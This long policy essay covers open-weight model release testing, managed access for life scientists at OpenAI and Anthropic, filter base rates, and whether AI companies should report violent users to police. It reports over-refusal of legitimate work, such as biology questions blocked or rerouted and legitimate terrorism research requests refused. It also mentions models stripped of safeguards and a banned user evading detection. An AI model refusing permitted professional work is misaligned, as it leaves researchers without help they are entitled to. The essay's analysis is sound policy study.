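Since people can alter an open-weight model, testing only the version the developer intends to publish underestimates the risk. The framework from the Chinese AI developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI (Tse and colleagues) recommends that developers also alter the model themselves and measure the most dangerous abilities they can bring out. It also recommends a lower threshold for concern for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the developer can't add protection after release.

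Developers have rarely reported such tests. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten model families released in 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organisations. Six developers mentioned removing unsafe training data, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing altered versions before release, and none mentioned a staged release. Developers may have taken precautions they didn't describe, but outsiders can't rely on those.

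Some developers publish biological tests. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests of scientific knowledge and of the ability to design and troubleshoot experiments. Meta concluded that an open release was unlikely to increase the risk of catastrophe, whether by helping less skilled people make moderately harmful weapons or highly skilled people make worse ones. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Meta kept the most sensitive tests private. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the field's methods as immature and many assessments as opaque.

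Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can publish green models with standard precautions, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should hold back red ones. Their example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, from August 2026. Selected security partners tested it in controlled settings, then more people got access through a hosted service, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is a real change from the company's GLM-4.5 report a year earlier, which mentioned none of the safeguards that Casper and colleagues looked for. But Z.AI is describing its own conduct, and staging helps only if the company is willing to stop when an early stage reveals a problem.

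Developers often compare a new model with what is already available, reasoning that a release adds little risk if people can already get the same help elsewhere. This comparison is fair for one release but can mislead over many. If ten releases in a row each raise the chance of a successful attack by 5%, the total increase is 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though each developer can truthfully say that its model made little difference. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative change as well.

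### The sites that distribute models and the firms that run them

Tech Against Terrorism opposes a ban on open models, even though the two altered models in its benchmark complied with nearly every request. It argues that the proportionate response is for developers to test for terrorist misuse before release and for governments to track the spread of models stripped of their safeguards. Its results give this position some support, since whether a model was open or closed did not determine how safe it was. A ban on open models would remove some that refuse dangerous requests fairly well and leave some poorly protected hosted models in use.

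Most people get open-weight models from a few large sites, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope. These sites can require documentation, check the identity of people who download the most capable models, and remove copies altered for harmful purposes. Firms that rent out computers to run the models can do more, because they deal with users directly and can monitor for misuse much as the developer of a hosted model would. These firms become more important as models grow too large to run on ordinary computers.

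Enforcing these duties would be difficult. Sites receive a huge number of uploads, and Casper and colleagues note that sites struggle to identify models that violate their rules. Someone can rename an altered model or combine it with another, and methods for tracing its origin don't yet work reliably across a whole site. Tse and colleagues add that a model's usage restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. Removing a model from every major site would leave existing copies in circulation. It would not stop an organised group. It would mainly hinder people who search casually and give up easily, which is a real benefit if many would-be attackers are like that.

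### How open should the most capable models be?

One argument for openness is that it helps research. Scientists usually need a model's weights to study how it works internally, and much of the research on safeguards in this section would be impossible without open models. Openness also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an outside company. Speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt a model to it.

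Openness also makes people less dependent on a few companies and countries. A company can raise the price of a hosted model, change it or withdraw it from a whole region, but it can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. This protects users from the developer, though it also makes an open release dangerous when something goes wrong.

People who favour limits on the most capable releases argue that a developer that wrongly holds back a model can publish it a year later, but one that wrongly publishes it can never undo the decision. Judge Warren reasoned in a similar way about the hydrogen bomb article in 1979. The argument is good but not conclusive, because delay also does harm. Researchers and small companies lose a year of work, and a firm that profits from keeping its model closed may find reasons to extend the delay. A limit also achieves little if a developer in another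 country publishes an equally capable model.

Tse and colleagues propose a grading that takes account of much of this. They would require the most intensive testing and outside audits for an open model that exceeds the best hosted ones, and only simple checks for models well behind. This would leave most open models alone and so preserve most of their benefits for privacy and research. It would make the most difference in biology, where a more capable model might give help that no downloadable model yet provides. It would do little to prevent attacks on venues, because the models people already have can help plan them.

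## How can legitimate researchers keep access?

A company that hosts a model can use managed access, which means giving sensitive information or abilities only to people who have passed a check of their identity and purpose. It can then help a vaccine laboratory with a question that it would refuse from an anonymous account. Without managed access, the company has to choose one level of caution for everybody, and a level strict enough to stop attackers will also shut out people who do necessary work.

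### Who needs sensitive answers?

Vaccine and pathogen researchers have the clearest need for access, because they grow and study the same organisms that an attacker might want. Chemists have a similar interest in toxic compounds, because they need to know how a poison acts to design an antidote.

Bomb-disposal technicians have to understand improvised devices to make them safe. They learn much of this through military and police courses whose students are already vetted, so a chatbot's refusal probably hinders them less than it hinders a biologist. Concert hall security staff may have no such courses to help them plan against an attack.

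Terrorism scholars read manuals and propaganda that would look alarming on someone else's computer. In 2008, British police arrested a master's student at the University of Nottingham who had downloaded an al-Qaeda manual from a US government website for his research. They held him for about a week, released him without charge and later paid him £20,000. A model that refuses to summarise such a manual for a scholar also mistakes research for a threat, though the refusal does far less damage than an arrest.

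Some journalists need to get the same answers as everybody else. The CNN reporters who posed as violent teenagers wanted to find out what a chatbot would tell a real one. If the companies had verified them as journalists and relaxed the safeguards, the test would not have shown this. Journalists doing this kind of work need permission to test a product without losing their accounts more than they need relaxed safeguards.

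### How often do models refuse legitimate requests?

The published over-refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's newest published classifier are all below 5%, but they were measured either on test questions the testers considered harmless or across all kinds of users. A working virologist asks mostly dual-use questions, so these rates don't show how often a model refuses her.

The most visible dispute began in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all subjects, including cybersecurity, and the rate for biologists must have been close to 100%. It also counts justified blocks along with mistaken ones.

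According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, AI researchers reacted angrily when they learned that Anthropic was rerouting biology and chemistry questions from Claude Fable 5 to an earlier model. Users still got an answer, at first from Claude Opus 4.8 and later from Opus 5, so the headline of The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) is a little unfair in calling this a refusal. Rerouting made no difference to a pupil asking how cells divide, but it was effectively a refusal for a scientist who needed abilities that only Fable offered.

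Anthropic's August revision of the classifier mainly helped patients, students and clinicians. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable still wasn't "usable for professional biology research and drug development". An 85% cut in biology fallbacks leaves about 150 of every 1,000, and most of those probably affect the specialists who need the model most.

On the page for its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI also acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

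Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark gives the closest available estimate of how often models fail to help people who work on terrorism or explosives. Models did not comply with 58% of its requests that gave a legitimate purpose. A terrorism scholar who states her purpose honestly could expect to be turned away often, though the benchmark's questions may be more operational than the ones she would ask.

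### Why an accurate filter flags mostly innocent people

The wrongly flagged questions about venues in the earlier example illustrate what statisticians call the base-rate problem: attackers are rare, so most alarms are false. Suppose that users send 100 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The numbers of true and false alarms are then

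100 × 0.95 = 95

99,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 500,000.

Only about one in 5,300 flagged requests is malicious. Spending five minutes on each flagged request would take one staff member roughly 5,200 eight-hour days. Making the filter more sensitive would hardly help, because catching all 100 malicious requests would add only five true alarms and would not reduce the 500,000 false ones.

A narrower filter might wrongly flag only 0.05% of harmless requests but catch 80% of malicious ones instead of 95%. False alarms would fall by 90%, to about 50,000, while the number of malicious requests that get through would rise from five to 20.

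Identity checks instead reduce false alarms by letting the company exempt legitimate researchers whose questions look most dangerous. Suppose specialists send 1% of all requests but cause 400,000 of the original 500,000 false alarms, which means the filter flags four in ten of their questions. If the company verifies the specialists behind three-quarters of those alarms and exempts them from the filter, 300,000 false alarms disappear. Suppose also that five of the 100 malicious requests come from people who passed the check. The filter no longer examines those five, and it catches 95% of the other 95, or about 90.

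| | True alarms | Malicious requests missed | False alarms | Flagged requests per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad filter | 95 | 5 | 500,000 | 5,300 |
| Narrower filter | 80 | 20 | 50,000 | 630 |
| Broad filter with checked identity | 90 | 10 | 200,000 | 2,200 |
| Narrower filter with checked identity | 76 | 24 | 20,000 | 260 |

The last row assumes that identity checks also remove 60% of the narrower filter's false alarms. All the numbers are invented, but no plausible change to them would make most flagged requests malicious. A single flag is therefore very weak evidence against the sender.

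The table may understate how useful the narrower filter is, because it counts requests rather than attackers, and an attacker with a long project has to send many requests. If ten attackers each sent ten requests, a filter that caught 80% would flag about eight from each. Few ordinary users would ever be flagged eight times, so a company that reviewed accounts over time could find the attackers among a much smaller group. That group would also include any unverified toxicologists. This is another reason to check specialists' identities, because repeated flags from everyone else would then be more informative.

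### How managed access works

OpenAI, for example, has published the terms of its scheme for biologists who want to use its main models, in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Organisations apply through a named person with authority to act for them. A biologist who works alone, or whose university won't sign up, has no obvious way to get access.

OpenAI then checks the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority, and whether the proposed research fits the institution's mission. It may ask for more documents before approval or at any time afterwards. Applicants also promise to have channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for watching for insiders who might misuse the access.

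An approved organisation can use the models for the purposes in its application. OpenAI's list of possible purposes ranges from vaccine development and public health to supervised teaching and regulatory work. The terms don't specify subjects, so a scientist can't tell from them which questions the models will now answer.

The customer does much of the monitoring. Its named person must oversee how staff use the programme, and the customer must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours. A careful scheme would record who asked each question, for which project and when, so that an investigator could reconstruct what happened. These records are sensitive because a drug company's questions may reveal what it is about to patent, and it will want to know who at the AI company can read them.

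OpenAI may suspend or end a customer's access at its sole discretion and without a refund, and the terms set out no way to appeal. If someone breaks the terms and a third party is harmed, the customer has to cover OpenAI's costs, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. A large drug company can take on that liability more easily than a small laboratory.

Not every tool needs this much checking. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), Carter and Butchello of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, propose stricter checks for riskier tools in specialised biological software. Most users of a low-risk tool would then never have to fill in a form like OpenAI's.

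### The programmes for life scientists in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both widened access for life scientists during 2026. The table gives the position at the end of the year.

| Programme | Who can apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | OpenAI's main models for approved biological work |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations in any country | A specialised model for life-science research |
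| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | Vetted developers of tools against pandemics and biological threats | Sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Organisations doing biomedical research | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |
| Anthropic, AI for Science | Researchers at universities and non-profits | Free use of standard models, with the usual rules |

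GPT-Rosalind began in April as a preview for a few business customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI reserved it for organisations working to improve human health, doing legitimate research and maintaining strong security. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in May the company added the biodefence programme and offered federal agencies early access. OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide in September, with published prices from October, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

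Anthropic started later. In August, it said in *Expanding support for scientists* that biologists and chemists would have to use Opus models for now, while it set up a programme with the US government for access to its strongest ones. The programme had just enrolled its first participants. By November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply for Mythos, the version of the model with fewer safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Biologists therefore waited about five months after the launch of Fable 5 for a general route to its full abilities.

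Anthropic's AI for Science programme gives researchers free credits to use its standard models, but the company warns applicants that the credits don't exempt them from its usage policy. A virologist with a grant can therefore run into the same blocks as anyone else.

These programmes don't cover bomb-disposal technicians, heads of stadium security or historians of terrorism, and extending them would be difficult. Biologists mostly work for institutions that a company can look up and that already have safety committees. Police forces could similarly vouch for their own bomb technicians. But private security firms vary widely, and many countries deliberately don't license journalists, because a government could use licensing to silence them.

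### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists once tried to set up managed access in a hurry, and failed. In 2011, research groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists commonly use to study human flu. H5N1 rarely infected people, but about 60% of those with confirmed infections had died. Fouchier submitted his results to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

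In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that both journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Health officials and flu researchers with a good reason to see the details would get them privately.

But nobody had a system for doing this. It would have required deciding who qualified, in dozens of countries, and then stopping the recipients from passing the details on. Officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating were among those with the strongest claim, because they wanted to know which changes in the virus to watch for. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, most of the experts favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

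The advisory board reconsidered in March, after both groups had revised their papers. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and supported full publication of Fouchier's by 12 votes to six. It did so partly because there was no workable way to share the details, and partly because the revised papers had persuaded most members that the danger was smaller than they had thought. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June. The Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to an American journal, and he applied under protest.

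The dispute led flu researchers to stop such experiments for about a year and the US government to introduce new rules for reviewing dual-use research. But the attempt to restrict the details came after the experiments were over and many people had read the papers, and it drew wide attention to them. Restricting part of a result requires deciding beforehand who will hold that part and who may see it.

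### Tiered release and graded data

Scientists at Microsoft did make those decisions beforehand when they published a study of DNA screening in *Science* in 2025. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, Wittmann and colleagues worked with four of these companies to test the software, then developed patches that greatly improved it. Other scientists needed the data to check the results and build better screening, but an attacker could have used the same data to look for remaining weaknesses.

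Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a system of tiered access run with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. The paper is public, but scientists who want the data or software apply to IBBIS, where experts review who they are and why they are asking. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, and successful applicants sign an agreement before receiving any of it.

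The journals had no such system in 2012. This system also takes the decision away from the company that did the research, which has an interest in how others judge its work. A committee can read the applications for one study's data because few people will want the data. But scientists ask chatbots too many questions each day for a committee to review, so for a model, the committee would have to approve people instead of requests.

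A 2026 proposal would sort biological data by risk before anyone trains a model on them. More than 100 researchers had endorsed a call to prevent misuse of biological AI, and *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) describes how controls on data could help. Its companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), defines five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4, based on how much a type of data is expected to add to a model's dangerous abilities, such as predicting which variants of a virus would spread more easily. Each level has its own technical restrictions.

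Most biological data would remain open under this scheme. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the controls on the small top tier to how hospitals and researchers already handle sensitive health records. Geneticists, for instance, routinely apply for access to people's genomes, and research in the field has continued.

Grading data by what a model could learn from them is harder than listing dangerous pathogens, a problem Bloomfield discussed in an interview with Lawfare. Anyone can check whether a virus is on a list, but predicting what a dataset will contribute to a model takes experiments, and the answer may change if training methods improve. But a list would restrict a lot of harmless data about the viruses on it and miss some dangerous data about mild ones.

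The scheme's other weakness is that nobody can recall data already on the web, and people can use those data to undo filtering, as Maiwald and colleagues did. Controls can still matter for data that scientists have yet to produce, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* includes separate rules for those. The paper argues that data controls may be among the most effective measures available. This seems plausible for specialised biological models, which need particular data, but less so for chatbots, which help largely by explaining what is in textbooks and papers.

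Delays can also lead to deaths. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, a University of Virginia blog post (2026) by a supporter of the scheme, discusses how it would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Scientists posted the genome of the new virus online in January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design within days. A week spent checking applications would have more than doubled that time. A system of graded data therefore needs a tested emergency procedure and a rule that data are open by default if officials can't decide quickly.

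*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), from the same university, treats the data levels and Carter and Butchello's framework as complementary, because the data levels control what goes into a biological tool and the framework controls who may use it.

### Small laboratories and foreign ones

Identity checks favour large, rich, well-known organisations. A drug company already has a compliance department that can answer OpenAI's questions about background checks and separation of duties. A laboratory of four people may do equally good work but have nobody free to monitor insider threats. Finding someone would be especially hard if the most likely threat were the head of the laboratory.

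Foreign scientists often wait longer too. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, reports that the preview was open only to customers in the United States, so everyone else waited about five months. Many scientists who monitor outbreaks work in countries where an American company will find it hard to verify their institutions, and they may need help most urgently when an outbreak begins.

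Nationality is an especially crude test. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The concern was cybersecurity, not biology, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans. The government has since lifted the restriction. A company that had already checked its specialist users could at least have kept their access open.

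Anthropic's discounted plans for scientists suggest a lighter method. The company verifies the head of a laboratory at a university or non-profit, who can then add other researchers. Using this arrangement for sensitive access would spare small laboratories most of the paperwork, but it would rely on one busy laboratory head to notice if a member was asking strange questions.

### Insiders with credentials

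An identity check establishes who someone is, but a real scientist can have bad intentions. The government specialist whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters would have passed any check described here. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude* (Barmann, 2026) reported that one case involved a foreign military laboratory studying a mosquito-borne virus.

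Armies also study such viruses to protect their soldiers, and outsiders can't tell this laboratory's purpose from the public accounts. Its staff presumably were qualified whatever that purpose was, so credentials could not have revealed it. Anthropic had to judge from how the scientists used the model.

The objection is stronger than its supporters usually make it. Several of the biology studies suggest that models help trained people more than novices. If so, managed access gives the most help to the people best able to misuse it. In the invented example above, the five malicious requests from verified users might be more dangerous than the other 95 combined.

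A specialist who wants to do harm needs a model less than a novice does, so refusing her prevents less harm. Verified users are also few enough to monitor closely, and they know that the company has their names. These points support managed access only if the company keeps monitoring users after approving them, rather than switching off all its safeguards.

Companies can also exempt a group without much thought. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. That number is not evidence that any contractor asked for a weapon, but at the invented example's rate of one per million, those exchanges would include about 133 malicious requests. Anthropic raised its earlier assessment of the risk.

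### Who decides who counts as a scientist?

AI companies currently decide who gets access. They earn money from the customers they approve and suffer bad publicity if they approve the wrong one, and both incentives favour a large drug company over an unknown laboratory. An AI company that develops drugs, or has a partner that does, might also receive an access request from a competitor. These decisions can go wrong even when made in good faith, and a scientist who can't appeal can't correct a simple mistake.

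A government could manage some of the access itself. A memo from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2026) argues for a federal system of managed access to biological data, which are now scattered across repositories with different rules. It presents tiered controls as a way to share more data safely, since combining the data without controls would create new risks. A public body would have to follow published rules and could offer appeals. However, the order of 12 June also came from a government, and scientists in other countries would have good reason to worry about depending on the US government for access.

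An independent organisation could instead verify each scientist once for all the companies. IBBIS already does something like this for one dataset. Small laboratories would fill in one application instead of five, and no company would have to show its competitors whom it had approved. The organisation could hear appeals and publish how many applicants it had rejected, from which countries and for what reasons. The companies would still monitor how people used their models and could cut off anyone who seemed dangerous.

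## When should a company report a user to the police?

After a company closes a dangerous user's account, that person can still carry out an attack without the model's help. Losing that help may matter a good deal to someone planning a biological attack. It matters much less to someone planning to attack a school or a concert hall, because a model mostly saves them time on ordinary facts. But the company may be the only one that knows this person is thinking about killing people. For attacks on venues, telling the police could do more good than refusing to answer.

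A single question rarely gives such a warning. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that a message may seem harmless on its own but be part of a more worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several. The warning is clearest when the user has also stated an intention, as the fictional boys in the CCDH and CNN test did. Two mass shootings have led to lawsuits over how OpenAI handled, or should have handled, such signs.

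### Tumbler Ridge

Canadian police say that on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia, and then herself. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI had noticed her the previous June. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking the policy but did not contact the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent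 ChatGPT logs*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that about a dozen employees had discussed alerting the police and that management decided against it.

After OpenAI closed the account, she used ChatGPT through a second one, which the company's system for detecting repeat offenders missed. OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police to the first account, according to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026).

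The lawsuits allege more than OpenAI accepts. Survivors, bereaved families and British Columbia have sued in California, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counted 37 claims after one round of filings. The province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who wanted to contact the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes an amended complaint filed on 8 December by the husband of the educational assistant. He alleges that OpenAI twice rejected its investigators' recommendation to refer the account, that concern for its reputation and valuation influenced the decision, and that ChatGPT kept helping the shooter plan after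 the ban.

OpenAI denies that Altman was involved or that it was protecting its valuation or public image. No court has ruled on whether the company is liable, and a hearing on its motion to dismiss is due on 11 February 2027. In the motion, OpenAI says that the model declined more than 1,800 prompts and produced over 500 messages urging professional help, and that more than 10,000 messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff. The lack of a named target helps the company's case, but the refusals could count against it if many of them concerned violence, because the model would then have repeatedly detected violent content that nobody reported to the police.

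Outsiders will be able to check some of these claims. British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). But on 3 December, a judge ruled that most of the conversations could become public, with specific guidance on weapons and explosives removed.

It is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack. NPR reports that local police already knew the shooter, had visited her home several times over mental health concerns, and had temporarily removed firearms from the home. The plaintiffs argue that officers who knew this history would have understood a warning from OpenAI better than the company did. That is plausible, since OpenAI could see only her conversations. But the police already had considerable evidence of danger without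 the chats and did not prevent the shooting.

### Florida State University

The suspect in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University allegedly discussed plans for a campus attack with ChatGPT beforehand, according to a Politico article reproduced in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, widened an investigation of OpenAI to cover possible criminal charges and sued the company on 1 June 2026, according to WFSU News' *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026). In September he asked a judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it added safety measures, according to Kveglis's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (2026). A halt might put pressure on OpenAI, but it would not by itself change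 when the company reports users of its existing models.

A survivor filed a federal lawsuit in August, claiming that ChatGPT had helped plan the attack (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI*). In its answer to a woman's suit over the same shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A group of states is also investigating OpenAI over possible harm to users, and the company says it cooperated with law enforcement over both shootings (PBS, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

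The Canadian dispute is mainly about what OpenAI decided after its staff reviewed the account and discussed what to do. In the Florida case, if OpenAI is right that it could not have known, a duty to report what reviewers find would have made no difference. Only a duty to monitor everyone's conversations more closely could have helped.

### How OpenAI reviews a flagged account

When OpenAI's automated tools flag an account for possible violence, a trained reviewer reads the exchange in context. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, find a breach of policy, or pass the case on for a closer look. If the breach is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account. It also tries to close the user's other accounts and block new ones. The user can appeal.

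OpenAI investigates further in a small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm, and staff rate the risk against structured criteria. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

A threat is credible if the person seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent if it may happen soon. If someone writes in detail for months about an attack he wants to commit next year, the threat may be credible but not imminent. OpenAI became aware of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account eight months before the attack, so a strict test of imminence would probably have ruled out a referral even if reviewers had believed what the shooter wrote. But police and relatives can do the most when an attack is still far off.

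OpenAI has relaxed its test for reporting a user to the police. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* described an earlier version, under which a reviewer could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. By February 2026, a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to meet the test. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the account it had closed in June 2025. The rule still includes the word "imminent", but OpenAI must be reading it more loosely, because the facts about that account have not changed.

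The letter also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds for automated flags. AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (2026) cites press reports from May that OpenAI employees had raised alarms about failures to report violent threats.

### How many users OpenAI refers

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is a little over two a day from a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI did not give figures for earlier quarters or say how many referrals led to arrests, how many concerned a planned mass attack, or which countries received them. The total therefore doesn't show whether the looser criteria led to more reports or whether the reports were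 justified.

For comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports about child safety from January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find. A reviewer can usually recognise such material on sight, whereas assessing a threat requires predicting whether the user will act on it. In the same six months, governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests. At these rates, OpenAI volunteers information about possible violence more often than governments ask it for content.

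The company said its referrals were helping disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of telling ChatGPT over two months that he planned to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before a conditional release, and his lawyer denies his guilt. The other concerned a cyberstalking case in Florida. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* ("US man who told ChatGPT of murder plan arrested after OpenAI report") (박, 2026) describes a Florida man who had repeatedly written that he would kill his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had claimed to own several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none.

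These referrals may have saved lives, though nobody can know what either man would have done. Both had allegedly threatened particular people, and such threats are easier to assess than a vague wish to attack a crowd. The Brazilian lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police could not tell whether the man had raised the violent ideas himself or was responding to the chatbot, which matters for judging his guilt and the danger he posed.

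In October, OpenAI promised to publish a report on community safety every six months, starting in early 2027. It also announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, restrict practical information about weapons for users it believes to be under 18, and be able to end conversations with people who keep fixating on hurting someone. Ending a conversation may interrupt a dangerous line of thought, but it also stops the company from seeing how that thinking develops, so it is a poor substitute for a referral to the police when the threat is serious.

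### The comparison with therapists

People who want a legal duty to warn often cite the rule for therapists. In 1969, a student at the University of California told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the student and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her about two months later. The Supreme Court of California ruled in 1976 that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

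The comparison with therapists is reasonable in one way, because some users confide in a chatbot as they would in a therapist, and a company whose staff have read a threat may be the only outsider who knows about it. If a therapist's promise of confidentiality has an exception for when another person's life is at risk, a company's privacy policy should have one too.

But a therapist knows the patient, can ask follow-up questions, and is trained to tell a fantasy from an intention. A reviewer has a transcript, which may contain a novelist's draft or a teenager's bad joke. Therapists also have other options, such as seeing the patient more often or arranging hospital care. OpenAI has begun to add alternatives. It can notify parents when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, and in April it said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. These may suit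 many people better than a visit from the police, though a relative can't always stop someone who has a gun.

The therapist's duty is also a poor fit for attacks on venues. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims, but someone who wants to shoot strangers may never name a victim. OpenAI's point that thousands of messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff would matter under such a rule. A law meant to prevent mass shootings would have to cover threats against a place or a kind of place, so it would also cover many more people who have no intention of doing what they write about.

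### The case against reporting more

Attackers are so rare that most automated flags point to innocent people, and a law requiring companies to report every flag would overwhelm the police with false alarms. This is a good argument against automatic reporting, but a weaker one against requiring a report only after trained staff have read a conversation and concluded that the user may carry out an attack, because by then they have dismissed most of the false alarms. The disputed account in Tumbler Ridge had reached that stage of review.

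Penalties could still push companies to report too many users. If a company can lose a lawsuit over an attack it failed to report but faces no penalty for reporting an innocent person, it will report whenever it is in doubt. Leaving the decision to the company gives it a reason to report too few, because a referral draws attention to a dangerous user's conversations with its product. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that this kind of concern affected OpenAI's decision, which OpenAI denies. A rule would have to penalise companies for reckless reports as well as for recklessly failing to report.

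A false report can lead to a search, an arrest or the loss of a job for an innocent person, and armed officers can endanger someone in a mental health crisis. People who hear of such cases may stop telling chatbots about violent thoughts. Some would then miss advice to seek help, and reviewers would miss warnings. Nobody has measured how many users would react this way, but the risk is a reason for companies to state plainly what they report, so that users don't fear that any dark remark will bring the police.

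Others might move to models that nobody monitors. Researchers funded by the US Department of Homeland Security told Congress in April 2026 that extremists were increasingly turning to models without safeguards. If a person runs such a model at home, no company can report him. Reporting is therefore less effective against careful plotters, but not everyone is careful. The Tumbler Ridge shooter returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI had banned her, even though she knew from the ban that the company had noticed something. One case can't show how common this is, but it suggests that some of the people most in need of attention will keep using models that a company monitors.

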